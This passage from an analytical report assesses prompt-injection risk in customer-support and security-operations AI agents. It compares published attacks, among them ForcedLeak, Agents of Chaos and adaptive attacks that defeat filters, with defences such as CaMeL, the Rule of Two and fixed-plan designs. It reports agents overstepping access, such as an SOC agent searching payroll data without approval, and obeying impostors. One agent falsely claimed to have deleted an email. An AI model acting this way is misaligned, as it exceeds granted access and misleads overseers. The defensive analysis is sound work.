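Removing one outbound path usually achieves less. Suppose the attacker wants customer records, the four numbers are the same, and three-quarters of the leaks the permissions allow would go by email and the rest through image links. Blocking email cuts the third term from 0.8 to 0.2 and the chance of a loss to 0.0045. But once attackers notice and switch to image links, the third term may rise most of the way back to 0.8. Similarly, researchers who attacked Agentforce found a new way to get data out after each repair.

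An ordinary test can't easily measure how often an agent obeys planted instructions after reading them, because an agent that never opens the record containing them looks as if it had resisted. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by starting each trial when the planted text first enters the agent's context. The researchers replay the agent's saved tool calls up to that point and check that the rebuilt prompt matches the original exactly. They then let the agent continue several times and count how often it complies.

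The factors in a risk estimate affect one another, so a deployer cannot simply take each one from a different study. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), attacks never succeeded in five of 20 simulated scenarios, all of which required destructive or high-privilege tools, such as one that deletes files. The model complied more often when told to email an attacker. Removing that agent's delete tool might therefore prevent fewer losses than removing its email tool. Each extra turn before the agent read the planted text also cut the odds of success to about a third, so one extra turn would reduce a 5% chance of compliance to below 2%.

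### Text from strangers

Public input fields make it more likely that an attacker's text will reach the agent. For their log experiments, Pandey and Bhujang assumed an attacker who has no password or access to the company's network, and knows only that a language model reads the logs at some point. Every visitor to a public website is in that position. The evidence for this condition is strong, because researchers have repeatedly used open forms, inboxes and logs to reach agents in real products.

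Planted text also has no effect until the agent reads it. Noma, which discovered ForcedLeak, listed "predictable employee queries that trigger processing of attacker-controlled data" among the conditions that made the attack possible, Salesforce Ben reports. If a sales team asks its agent to summarise the new leads every Monday, an attacker can count on the text being read within a week. Noma also found that the agent answered general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce data, a sign that it might accept other tasks outside its job.

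An agent that investigates alerts may read only part of the evidence, so it may miss text that an attacker has planted. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested two models on simulated alerts after planting text in half of the log fields that an attacker could write to. The cheaper model, flash-lite, encountered the text in 13 cases, while Google's Gemini 4 encountered it in seven. Attackers who can write to more fields, or who know which fields the agent always checks, have a better chance of getting the agent to read their text.

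### Access beyond the task

Excess access raises the third term, because the agent can do more of what an attacker might ask for, and often the fourth, because each success can do more damage. For example, Tenable's travel agent needed to change dates but could also change prices.

Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, describes a large financial services firm that gave its SOC an "AI analyst". During a phishing investigation, the agent searched human resources and payroll data without approval to learn more about an employee. The firm found out only through an audit. Patel does not name the firm or give a source, so outsiders cannot check this anecdote. The anecdote involves no attacker, but if it is true, anyone who had planted text in that investigation could have tried to use the same access.

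Patel plausibly suggests that companies give an agent broad access for a trial, intending to narrow it later, but six months later the trial account is still active and the team depends on it. Patel gives no figures for how often this happens.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that agent software should treat the model as an untrusted user and pass its every request through a layer the model cannot alter. An operating system restricts what each user can reach, so a user who falls for a fraud can do only limited harm.

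Researchers tested four open-source agents: OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, and three similar systems, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Each ran on a virtual machine that the researchers reset before every attack, while monitoring software in the operating system recorded what the agent actually did. An attack counted as a success if it worked at least once in three attempts.

All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default. Five of them targeted protected parts of the system, such as stored passwords and the agent's own program files. With a sandbox switched on, Nanobot blocked all five, while IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four. These results are consistent with limited access making agents harder to compromise, but the four agents also differ in other ways that may explain part of the gap.

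### One account for every customer

Many support agents connect to the customer database through a single account that can read everyone's records. Every request reaches the database from this same trusted account, whichever customer is in the chat, so only the agent can stop one customer from seeing another's records. Tenable's agent failed to do this when the researchers asked for three bookings by number.

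Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in the software that runs agents. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, so one program cannot normally read another's data. The four agents had no such barrier between users. An attacker messaging as an ordinary user was able to extract other users' conversations from all four. All four also sent messages to outsiders when an attacker asked, although their designers had built them mainly to reply to the person writing.

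The researchers used an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, and repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most still worked, though some had to be reworded. The leak between users did not work with GPT-5.5 within the researchers' budget, which suggests that a careful model can sometimes make up for a missing barrier.

These agents are personal assistants running with recommended settings, and three attempts per attack are too few to show reliably how often each one succeeds. The study is good evidence that the barrier was missing from these four products, but only indirect evidence about commercial support agents. Tenable's demonstration is more relevant to commercial support agents, though it covers a single agent that Tenable built itself.

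### Obeying people who are not in charge

If the model decides whether people are who they claim to be, an attacker needs only a convincing story. Li and colleagues provide the best evidence because they varied this condition on simulated phone lines and kept the attacks the same. Callers got past the identity check in 9–18% of attempts when the model could see the answers, and never when software kept the answers from it.

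*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures over a longer period. In February 2026, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw with their own email accounts, files and command lines, and talked to people on Discord, a chat service. Two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner, the person entitled to give it orders.

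The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners, running commands, moving files and listing folders for almost anyone whose request did not look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that some emails had gone missing, accused it of a breach of privacy and said that time was short. Ash handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number. When the same person asked for the whole email that contained it, the agent supplied the number along with bank and medical details, all of them invented for the test.

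Whether impersonation worked depended on where the conversation took place. A researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of the owner of Ash, an AI agent. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the account number was different and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There it accepted the name as proof, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative control. Several people had already tried and failed to impersonate the owner.

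The agents resisted many other attacks. They refused to forge an email's sender, alter stored emails, or follow commands hidden in an image or encoded text. One rejected more than 14 versions of a request that used fake system tags to claim special authority. Attacks that looked technical mostly failed, while ordinary requests with a plausible reason often worked, much as in Pandey and Bhujang's log tests.

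Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and did not estimate how often they occur. They also gave the agents unrestricted command lines and no limits on their tools, which few companies would allow a support agent. The study shows that capable models can make these mistakes, but companies cannot infer a failure rate from it.

### Acting and sending without approval

Without an approval step, an agent's mistake takes effect immediately. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) gives an example from laboratory tests of Claude Code and Codex. An agent had to compare an online shop's refunds with its orders, payments and returns. In the normal run, it issued two proper refunds and noted that the shop had already refunded another order. In the attacked run, it read a planted claim, checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, and issued a third refund of $3,612.59, which its report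 described as a correction.

A human approver might have stopped that refund, but only by looking beyond the agent's account of it, since the details matched real records. There is little evidence on how much approval helps. Chen and colleagues tested only agents that needed no approval. Shah's tests come closer to measuring this, since most models almost never requested a planted command when told not to fix anything.

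Outbound links and email also affect the third term, and they often determine whether data leaks. The evidence is strong because vendors stopped specific attacks on customer databases by blocking the outbound route those attacks used. These channels matter less when the attacker can read the agent's reply.

### Memory and hand-offs

If an agent has lasting memory, an attacker who wins its trust once can keep changing its instructions afterwards. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, a researcher proposed that he and an agent called Ash write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher kept the ability to edit it. He later added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of them Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document now listed them as banned.

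Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Hand-offs like this raise the first term for every agent further along, because the text comes from a fellow agent rather than an unknown source. In Costello's attack on ServiceNow, an agent with a harmless job recruited a more powerful one. The staged attacks in *Blocking at the Boundary* also passed through files, memory and work delegated to sub-agents before the harmful act.

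Contact between agents can also help. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher asked each of two agents to move a file, and one complied. When the agents discussed the request, the other warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and they agreed to be more careful. But when an email claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account, both agents asked that same account whether it was genuine and accepted the answer.

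*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges known attacks by date and counts the stages in each, such as getting in, gaining privileges, persisting and spreading. Attacks in 2023 had two or three stages. The first with five was Morris II, a March 2024 demonstration in which planted text persisted in stored emails and copied itself to other assistants. The trend shows that memory and hand-offs between assistants make longer attacks possible. The trend is weak evidence of what criminals do, because researchers have good reason to make each published demonstration more elaborate than the last.

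### Cheaper models and poor records

A weaker model raises only the second term, and the evidence that cheaper models are weaker is mixed. For the alert tests in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the researchers also planted text in the attack's own log entries, in every field an attacker could write to. Flash-lite wrongly closed one case because of the text, but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and treated the planted text as a further sign of malice. About 10% of verdicts changed anyway, so one closed case proves very little, and the researchers call their fixed phrases a weak test.

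PromptArmor's larger comparison found much bigger differences between models, so the choice of model matters. But Moonshot's results and the success of Friendly Fire against stronger models showed that price and release date do not reliably predict how well a model resists manipulation.

Poor records raise the fourth term, because nobody reverses a payment they don't know about. They also let the attacker continue, though they do little to help a first attack succeed. Patel says many SOCs do not record whether a person or the AI took a given step, but again gives no figures. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the logs of three of their four agents, so even a company that keeps records may not be able to rely on them.

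An agent's own report is a poor substitute for a record of its actions. Ash told a researcher that it had deleted a confidential email, but it had only disabled its own email program, and the message was still in the mailbox. Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. *Blocking at the Boundary* notes that a staged attack mixes harmless steps with harmful ones, and that knowing an attack took place does not show at which step someone had enough evidence to stop it. No one has measured how much losses would fall with better records.

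### What the main cases have in common

In the table, "yes" means the condition was present and contributed to the attack, and "no" means it was absent or made no difference. A question mark means the published accounts are inconclusive.

| Case | Anyone could submit text | Access beyond the task | One account for all customers | Identity left to the model | No human approval | Outbound link or email | Hand-off to another agent |
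|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram thefts | Yes | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tenable's travel agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ServiceNow planted ticket | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copy of McKinsey's agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ForcedLeak | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ShareLeak | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
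| PipeLeak | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ghostjacking, domain attack | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Friendly Fire | No | ? | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Some entries in the table are matters of judgement. In the Ghostjacking case, for example, the user had asked the agent to fix errors, so changing DNS records was arguably part of the task. The table leaves out the agent's own lasting memory because none of these attacks needed it. It also leaves out record-keeping and the choice of model, because the published accounts give too little detail about what records were kept or how a different model would have behaved.

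The table cannot show whether acting without a person's approval was the most dangerous condition, even though all nine agents did so. If 90% of all comparable agents acted without approval, and approval made no difference to safety, nine cases picked at random would still all lack approval 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Learning anything from the nine would require knowing how common the condition is among agents that nobody has compromised, and no such comparison group exists.

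The cases are also not a random sample. Researchers attack products they can get, through inputs they can reach, and they publish when the attack works. Public forms and missing approval would therefore be common in the table even if they did little to make compromise more likely. The only real attack, the Instagram thefts, resulted more from a broken check in ordinary software than from any condition listed in the table.

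A better study would choose several hundred deployments before anyone knew which would be attacked, record their conditions and follow them for a year or two. Even then, companies that require approval probably take other precautions, so the effects would be hard to separate. Experiments that change one condition at a time, as Li and colleagues did with identity checks, avoid that problem, but they test simulated companies.

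### Why companies accept these conditions

Most of these conditions also make an agent useful. A support agent has to read messages from strangers, and it gives better service if it remembers a customer's last complaint. Giving the agent one account for all customers is simpler than setting up separate permissions for each. Pilot projects start with broad access because nobody yet knows what the agent will need. At the firm in Patel's anecdote, analysts liked the agent, alerts were handled faster, and managers soon asked what else it could take over.

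Approving an agent's actions takes time. In a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, Anthropic argues for auto mode because under more cautious settings "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". The people who set an agent's permissions may also know little about security. Tenable says Copilot Studio's no-programming approach multiplies both productivity and risk.

404 Media reports that Meta advertised its support assistant as offering "Solutions, not just suggestions". An assistant that could only explain how to recover an account would have been much safer, but it would not have helped people who were already locked out. Some people who lost accounts in the thefts said they could not reach a human.

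Accepting the risk can make financial sense. With the invented probabilities from the start of this section, a retailer that receives 50 false claims a month for £200 each would lose about £180 a month, far less than it would pay someone to check every credit. This only works while there are few attackers. If a working method spread online, as the Instagram one did, and the retailer received 5,000 false claims a month, it would lose about £18,000 a month.

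The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. Meta decided what its assistant could do, but the account owners suffered much of the damage. According to *this week in security*, an intruder could read their direct messages, see their contact details and dates of birth, and take over any accounts linked to the first.

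## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most reliable defences are checks in ordinary software that limit what an agent can do, whatever text it has read. Training and filters make attacks harder, but researchers who keep adjusting their attacks have got past nearly all such defences they have tested. Limiting an agent also makes it less useful, and the strictest designs can halve the number of ordinary tasks it completes.

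### Ranking, marking and filtering

Developers train models to prioritise a deployer's instructions over text that a tool returns. Eric Wallace and colleagues described this kind of training in 2024, and researchers are still extending it, for instance with *IH-Challenge* (2026), a set of training examples. The training requires no extra work from deployers, because it is done before they receive the model.

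Deployers can also mark untrusted text themselves. Spotlighting labels outside text in the prompt, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Both add little overhead, but they may be unreliable, because Ye and colleagues found that labels affect a model less than writing style does.

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks text entering or leaving the agent. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Salesforce built for conversations between customers' AI agents and a company's own agents. It compares each message with the conversation so far and the company's written rules, then passes the message, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In Salesforce's own test on 5,212 messages, it caught 75% of violations, wrongly flagged about 2.3% of harmless messages and took less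 than a tenth of a second per message. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, caught 79% of violations but wrongly flagged a third of the harmless messages.

Even a low rate of false alarms creates work. Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 20 are hostile. At Salesforce's rates, the filter would flag 15 of the hostile messages and about 230 harmless ones. With GPT-6 Luna, staff would face more than 3,300 false alarms. Joseph and colleagues warn that teams in that position turn their safeguards off. The test used a fixed set of conversations, whereas a real attacker can reword a blocked message.

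### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much rewording helps attackers. They attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model, and the rest against prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

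Each automated attack ran in a loop in which a program proposed attacks, scored them and used the best ones to write the next batch. One version used calculations from inside the model, another trained an attacking model by trial and error, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they expected to work best.

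| Approach | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden tests that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76–95% for MELON |

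MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but 96% of the adaptive ones. Attackers can also defeat MELON, which runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, planted text probably caused it. Once the attacking program had information about how MELON worked, it wrote text that took effect only in the first run.

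On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants between them succeeded in all.

These figures show what a determined attacker, rather than a typical one, can achieve. The researchers allowed themselves a great deal of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a thief writing to a shop's support agent would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having as one layer of defence, because they stop some careless attackers.

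### Do the results hold for weaker attackers and newer models?

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave their attacker much less help. It learned only whether an attack had worked, and it had six rounds to improve each one. Even so, its attacks succeeded 28% of the time against a GPT-4o mini agent protected by the PIGuard filter, compared with 0% for fixed attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for a small Qwen model. Averaged over several defences, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive one 41.8%.

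Attacks also succeeded less often when the user's request was specific. With PIGuard, they succeeded 17% of the time when the user had specified the action and its details, but 54% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document required. When an agent's job is to find and follow instructions, a planted instruction looks like ordinary content. Deployers can therefore reduce the risk at no cost by making requests more specific, for example by asking an agent to list the errors in a log rather than to "fix any errors".

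Some developers have become more careful about their claims. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method, tested its models with an automated adaptive attack, but in most set-ups the attacking program never succeeded even once, so it had no success to learn from. The paper does not present this as evidence of robustness and calls resistance to adaptive attackers an open question.

The strongest recent result comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents for each attack. The agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and could make 320 attempts in total. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

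| Target model | Scenarios in which it resisted 150 attempts | Scenarios in which it resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon had one of the lowest attack success rates in PromptArmor's benchmark, but in these tests, where it also served as the attacker, persistent attacks on it succeeded in about a third of scenarios. These tests were harsher, partly because the researchers switched off the defences that Google runs around its models. They also chose harmless goals, such as logging a blood pressure reading, so a model could not protect itself by recognising a dangerous action. An attacker seeking a fraudulent refund might still get past a model this way, because the refund would also look harmless.

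### CaMeL: a plan that outsiders cannot change

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) works on the assumption that planted text will fool any model that reads it. It develops Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that can act and one that can only read. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. Suppose an employee of the retailer in the kettle example asks an agent to summarise ticket 4417 and email the summary to the warehouse manager.

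1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that reads the ticket, summarises it, looks up the manager's address in the staff directory and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the summary, the interpreter gives the ticket to a quarantined model that has no tools. It stores the summary without showing it to the privileged model.
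4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. The summary counts as an outsider's text because it came from the ticket, while the address counts as the company's own data.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule that the deployer has written. The rule for email might reject any address that came from an outsider. This address came from the staff directory, so the email goes out.

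The false staff note in the ticket cannot make the agent issue £200 of credit, because the program contains no step that issues credit. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, so the warehouse manager may read that staff have confirmed the damage.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection that a fixed plan provides, and tests whether it can extend to several agents working together. The labels and rules are meant to stop attacks that change the data in the plan but not the plan itself. For example, if the employee had asked the agent to reply to the address given in the ticket, the attacker could have put any address there. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, estimate how much the fixed plan and the labels and rules each contribute. They examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack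 needed a step that no sensible plan for the task would include. Stopping the attack in the other 47 depended on the labels and rules.

### What does the strictness cost?

In AutoDojo, at most 1.8% of adaptive attacks succeeded against CaMeL with any of the five models tested. But the agents completed only 26–53% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 63–90% without a defence. Garby and colleagues traced most of the loss to CaMeL's rules. When they ran CaMeL on banking tasks, agents completed 67–71% of tasks with the rules off and 37.5% with them on. Many ordinary requests, such as paying the bill in an attached file, require the agent to act on an outsider's data, which the rules forbid.

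Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a better completion rate of 67%, but they take the figure from another source. Their main concerns are practical. Using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and they calculate that a customer could wait more than ten seconds while an agent processes ten emails. A company with hundreds of tools must also write and maintain a rule for each.

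A more basic limitation in customer service is that CaMeL takes its plan from the user's request, so it relies on the user being trustworthy. That is usually a reasonable assumption for an employee's assistant. In a support chat, the user may be the attacker, so the plan has to come from the company.

Cheaper designs keep some of the protection. Progent has a model read the user's request and write a policy that allows only the tools the request needs, according to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026). DRIFT also sets limits in advance. It then checks the agent's later actions against those limits and removes instructions from the material the agent retrieves. ROPE, which shares several developers with AutoDojo, accepts a sensitive detail such as a payee only if it can trace the detail to the user. The table shows how these designs performed with GPT-4o mini. The last column gives results on AgentDyn,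 a second, more open-ended set of tasks.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Open-ended tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | 67% | 47% |
| Spotlighting | 52% | 47% | 60% | 37% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 28% | 44% | 25% |
| DataFilter | 13% | 33% | 65% | 42% |
| Progent | 8% | 8% | 63% | 7% |
| DRIFT | 3% | 6% | 49% | 18% |
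| ROPE | 6% | 4% | 60% | 43% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 26% | Not tested |

PIGuard was a poor trade-off, since it reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third and still let through more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks. Progent interfered little with ordinary tasks but was almost useless on open-ended ones, where the agent often learns what it needs to do only as it goes along. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that attackers can also target the model that writes Progent's policy, although Progent's developers reported success rates of only 0.5–4.2% when they attacked that part themselves. ROPE had the best balance between security and task completion, but it should be tested independently because some of its developers also helped create the benchmark.

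### Repairs and improvements to CaMeL

Garby and colleagues also found two ways CaMeL can leak secrets. Suppose a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich, and deletes the note if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the deletion, so CaMeL never labels the note as secret, even though it now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also reruns programs that fail. An attacker could learn one yes-or-no fact from each failure and piece together a whole secret over many reruns.

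Their replacement, an agent called Randori, runs on software they have mathematically proved tracks labels correctly. It practises each task on invented data before touching the real accounts. Its plan can also allow a specific use of outside data in advance, such as paying whatever bill is in the attached file. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Each figure comes from only 48 runs, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded.

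In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced. When the researchers removed Randori's ability to approve outside data, it completed 10 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks with the two models they tested. Tracking where data came from cannot distinguish an honest bill from a forged one, so the deployer must choose between paying some forged bills and refusing some real ones. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that better system design can recover only part of the lost usefulness, and that agents will need safe ways to make exceptions.

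CaMeL applies its rules as the program runs, so an agent may work for many minutes on an investigation before a rule blocks the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a checker that examines the whole plan before it runs. For example, if a plan would isolate a computer without approval from the incident response team, the checker finds the path that breaks the rule and sends the plan back for repair. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes another alternative, TACIT, which has no separate planner. It blocked all but one attack in its tests and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL.

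### Six patterns for simpler agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) observe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that most companies do not need an agent that can attempt any task. They therefore propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. They give six ways to achieve this, at least in part.

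| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Make it pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
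| Dual model | The model with tools handles outside text only through placeholders | Corrupt the value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the lookup, but not the wording of the answer |

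These agents can do less. A support agent with an action selector can send a customer a link to their last order, but it cannot help with a problem that its list of actions doesn't cover. An investigator often cannot write a complete plan in advance, because each search depends on what the last one found. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation because they doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

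A fixed list is also only as safe as the actions on it. If one of them is "issue store credit of up to £200", a customer can still get that credit by lying about a kettle. The patterns need to be combined with checks on who is asking and whether the claim is true.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

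- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to cover harmful actions as well as leaks, so it would have applied to the agent in the kettle example, which read a stranger's ticket, could reach the payment system and could issue credit.

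Meta's own support assistant also appears to have had all three properties. It took requests from strangers, had access to private accounts and could start a password reset. The rule did not forbid the assistant, because a working comparison of email addresses would have counted as validation. But applying the rule carefully would have drawn attention to the check that failed.

The rule does not specify which property a deployer should give up, and most support agents need all three. Meta admits that people may confirm warnings blindly, and that the rule is hard to apply to background tasks when nobody is available to approve actions. Meta also treats misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious outcome, outside the rule's scope. In a security operations centre (SOC), however, misinformation can be all an attacker needs. An agent that only reads logs and advises an analyst has two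 of the three properties and so complies with the rule, yet planted text can make it describe a break-in as routine.

### Checks that the model cannot waive

Many of the attacks on support agents would have failed if ordinary software had checked who was asking, as it did in the safer version of Li and colleagues' phone tests. The customer should sign in through the company's normal login page, and the software should then pass the customer's account number to every tool, because an attacker can try to change a number that the model supplies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise recommend that a furniture shop's chatbot be unable to reach any other customer's data during the session.

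These checks take little computing time, but they also lock out real owners who have lost access to their old mailbox, as in the Instagram case. A human agent, or a model with discretion, could consider other evidence, but code can only follow the recovery routes programmed into it, and each new route gives thieves something else to fake. The company has to lock out some real owners, pay staff to handle the exceptions or accept some thefts.

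Limits on where data can go are equally mechanical. A company can restrict a support agent to emailing the address on the customer's account, and use software to remove links and images that the company did not supply. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence for checking output this way. It tested nine sets of defences with more than 20,000 attacks aimed at making models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked the model's answers let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Most companies would find such a check harder to build, because the testers knew which secrets to look for. A support agent's answers can legitimately include names and addresses, so the software must determine whose they are.

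### Approving without reading

Human approval appears in almost every list of recommended defences, and it suits decisions that code cannot make. It works less well as the number of requests grows. Suppose an agent asks for approval 500 times a day and one request is fraudulent. A reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right 99.8% of the time and finish much sooner than a careful one. Nothing corrects this habit until someone discovers the fraud.

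Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Tallam and Miller call this prompt fatigue and suggest sorting actions into tiers. An agent could read harmless data without asking. It would need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files if outside data is involved, and stronger approval to send money or external email. This is sensible, but neither paper measures how many attacks reviewers catch under any arrangement.

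The content of requests matters as much as their number. The reviewer needs the original records instead of the agent's summary, with the parts that came from outsiders clearly marked. The request must also go to the right person. At ServiceNow, it went to the attacker.

### Redesigning the refund agent

The retailer in the kettle example could rebuild its agent along these lines:

1. The customer signs in before asking for money. The tools receive the account number from the login system and return only that customer's orders.
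2. A model without tools reads the complaint and fills in a form. It picks an order from the customer's list and a reason from four options: lost, damaged, wrong item or unwanted.
3. Ordinary code decides. It checks that the retailer has not already refunded the order, calculates the amount from the price paid, and sends it only to the original payment card.
4. If the customer reports a lost parcel and the courier's record agrees, the code pays up to £50 at once. For a damaged item, it looks for a confirmation that only staff can enter.
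5. Larger or unconfirmed claims go to an employee, who sees the photographs, the order and the courier's record instead of a summary by the model.
6. The customer receives a standard message at the address on the account.

If the attacker now submits ticket 4417 with its false staff note, the note can at most make the model select "damaged". The code finds no confirmation from staff and puts the claim in the queue. The attacker may still get money by sending a convincing photograph of somebody else's broken kettle, but that fraud would also work on a shop with no AI.

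The new agent is slower for some honest customers, because a damage claim made at midnight waits until morning. It also handles fewer kinds of problem. If a customer's parcel went to a neighbour who has since moved away, the claim fits none of the four reasons and an employee has to take over, whereas the old agent might have found a reasonable solution.

Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a week, the code settles 700, and employees spend four minutes on each of the other 300. The extra staff time is 20 hours a week, which costs about £1,300 a month at £15 an hour. That is much more than the £180 a month the retailer would lose to 50 false claims in the earlier example, but much less than the £18,000 it would lose once a working method had spread. A retailer could reasonably start with a higher limit for automatic payments, provided it can lower the limit within minutes.

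### Redesigning the alert-triage agent

The SOC agent needs a different design because it has to read hostile text. In the earlier example, an attacker copied data from an insurer's claims website and planted a note that described the traffic as a scheduled test. The redesigned agent may use text from outsiders to treat an alert as more serious, but never as less serious.

1. Ordinary code separates the fields that the insurer's systems produce from those that outsiders can write.
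2. The code compares the source address with a list of the testers' machines, and the size of the reply with the normal size. It closes an alert only if these trusted facts meet a written rule.
3. For each type of alert, the SOC has an approved plan of searches. The agent follows it using tools that cannot change anything.
4. A model without tools reads the outsiders' text and reports what it finds from a fixed list, such as database commands or text addressed to an AI. Its answer can raise the alert's priority but cannot lower it or close the alert.
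5. To isolate a computer, the agent needs approval from the incident response team, whose screen shows the original record. The SOC may waive this for ordinary laptops at night, because it can easily reconnect a laptop.
6. Each morning an analyst examines a random sample of the closed alerts.

The insurer's alert now stays open, because the source address is not on the testers' list and the reply was far larger than normal. The planted note can no longer close the alert, because none of the answers available to the model does so. The model may even report the note as a further sign of an attack. A fixed list of answers alone would not have been enough, since Pandey and Bhujang's attacks sometimes worked better when the model had few options.

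The attacker can also exploit the asymmetry in the other direction by filling the logs with alarming text to waste analysts' time. The SOC can reduce this problem by grouping alerts from the same source, but cannot eliminate it.

Analysts will also have more to do. Suppose the old agent closed 140 alerts a night and the new one can settle only 90 of them from trusted facts. At six minutes each, the remaining 50 take analysts five hours. If approval to isolate a server takes 20 minutes at 3 a.m., an intruder has 20 more minutes to spread. The agent also investigates less well, because it cannot follow an unusual clue in the attacker's commands unless the plan has a step for it. A SOC could recover some of this ability by letting the agent propose extra searches for an analyst to run, but that would not recover the lost time.

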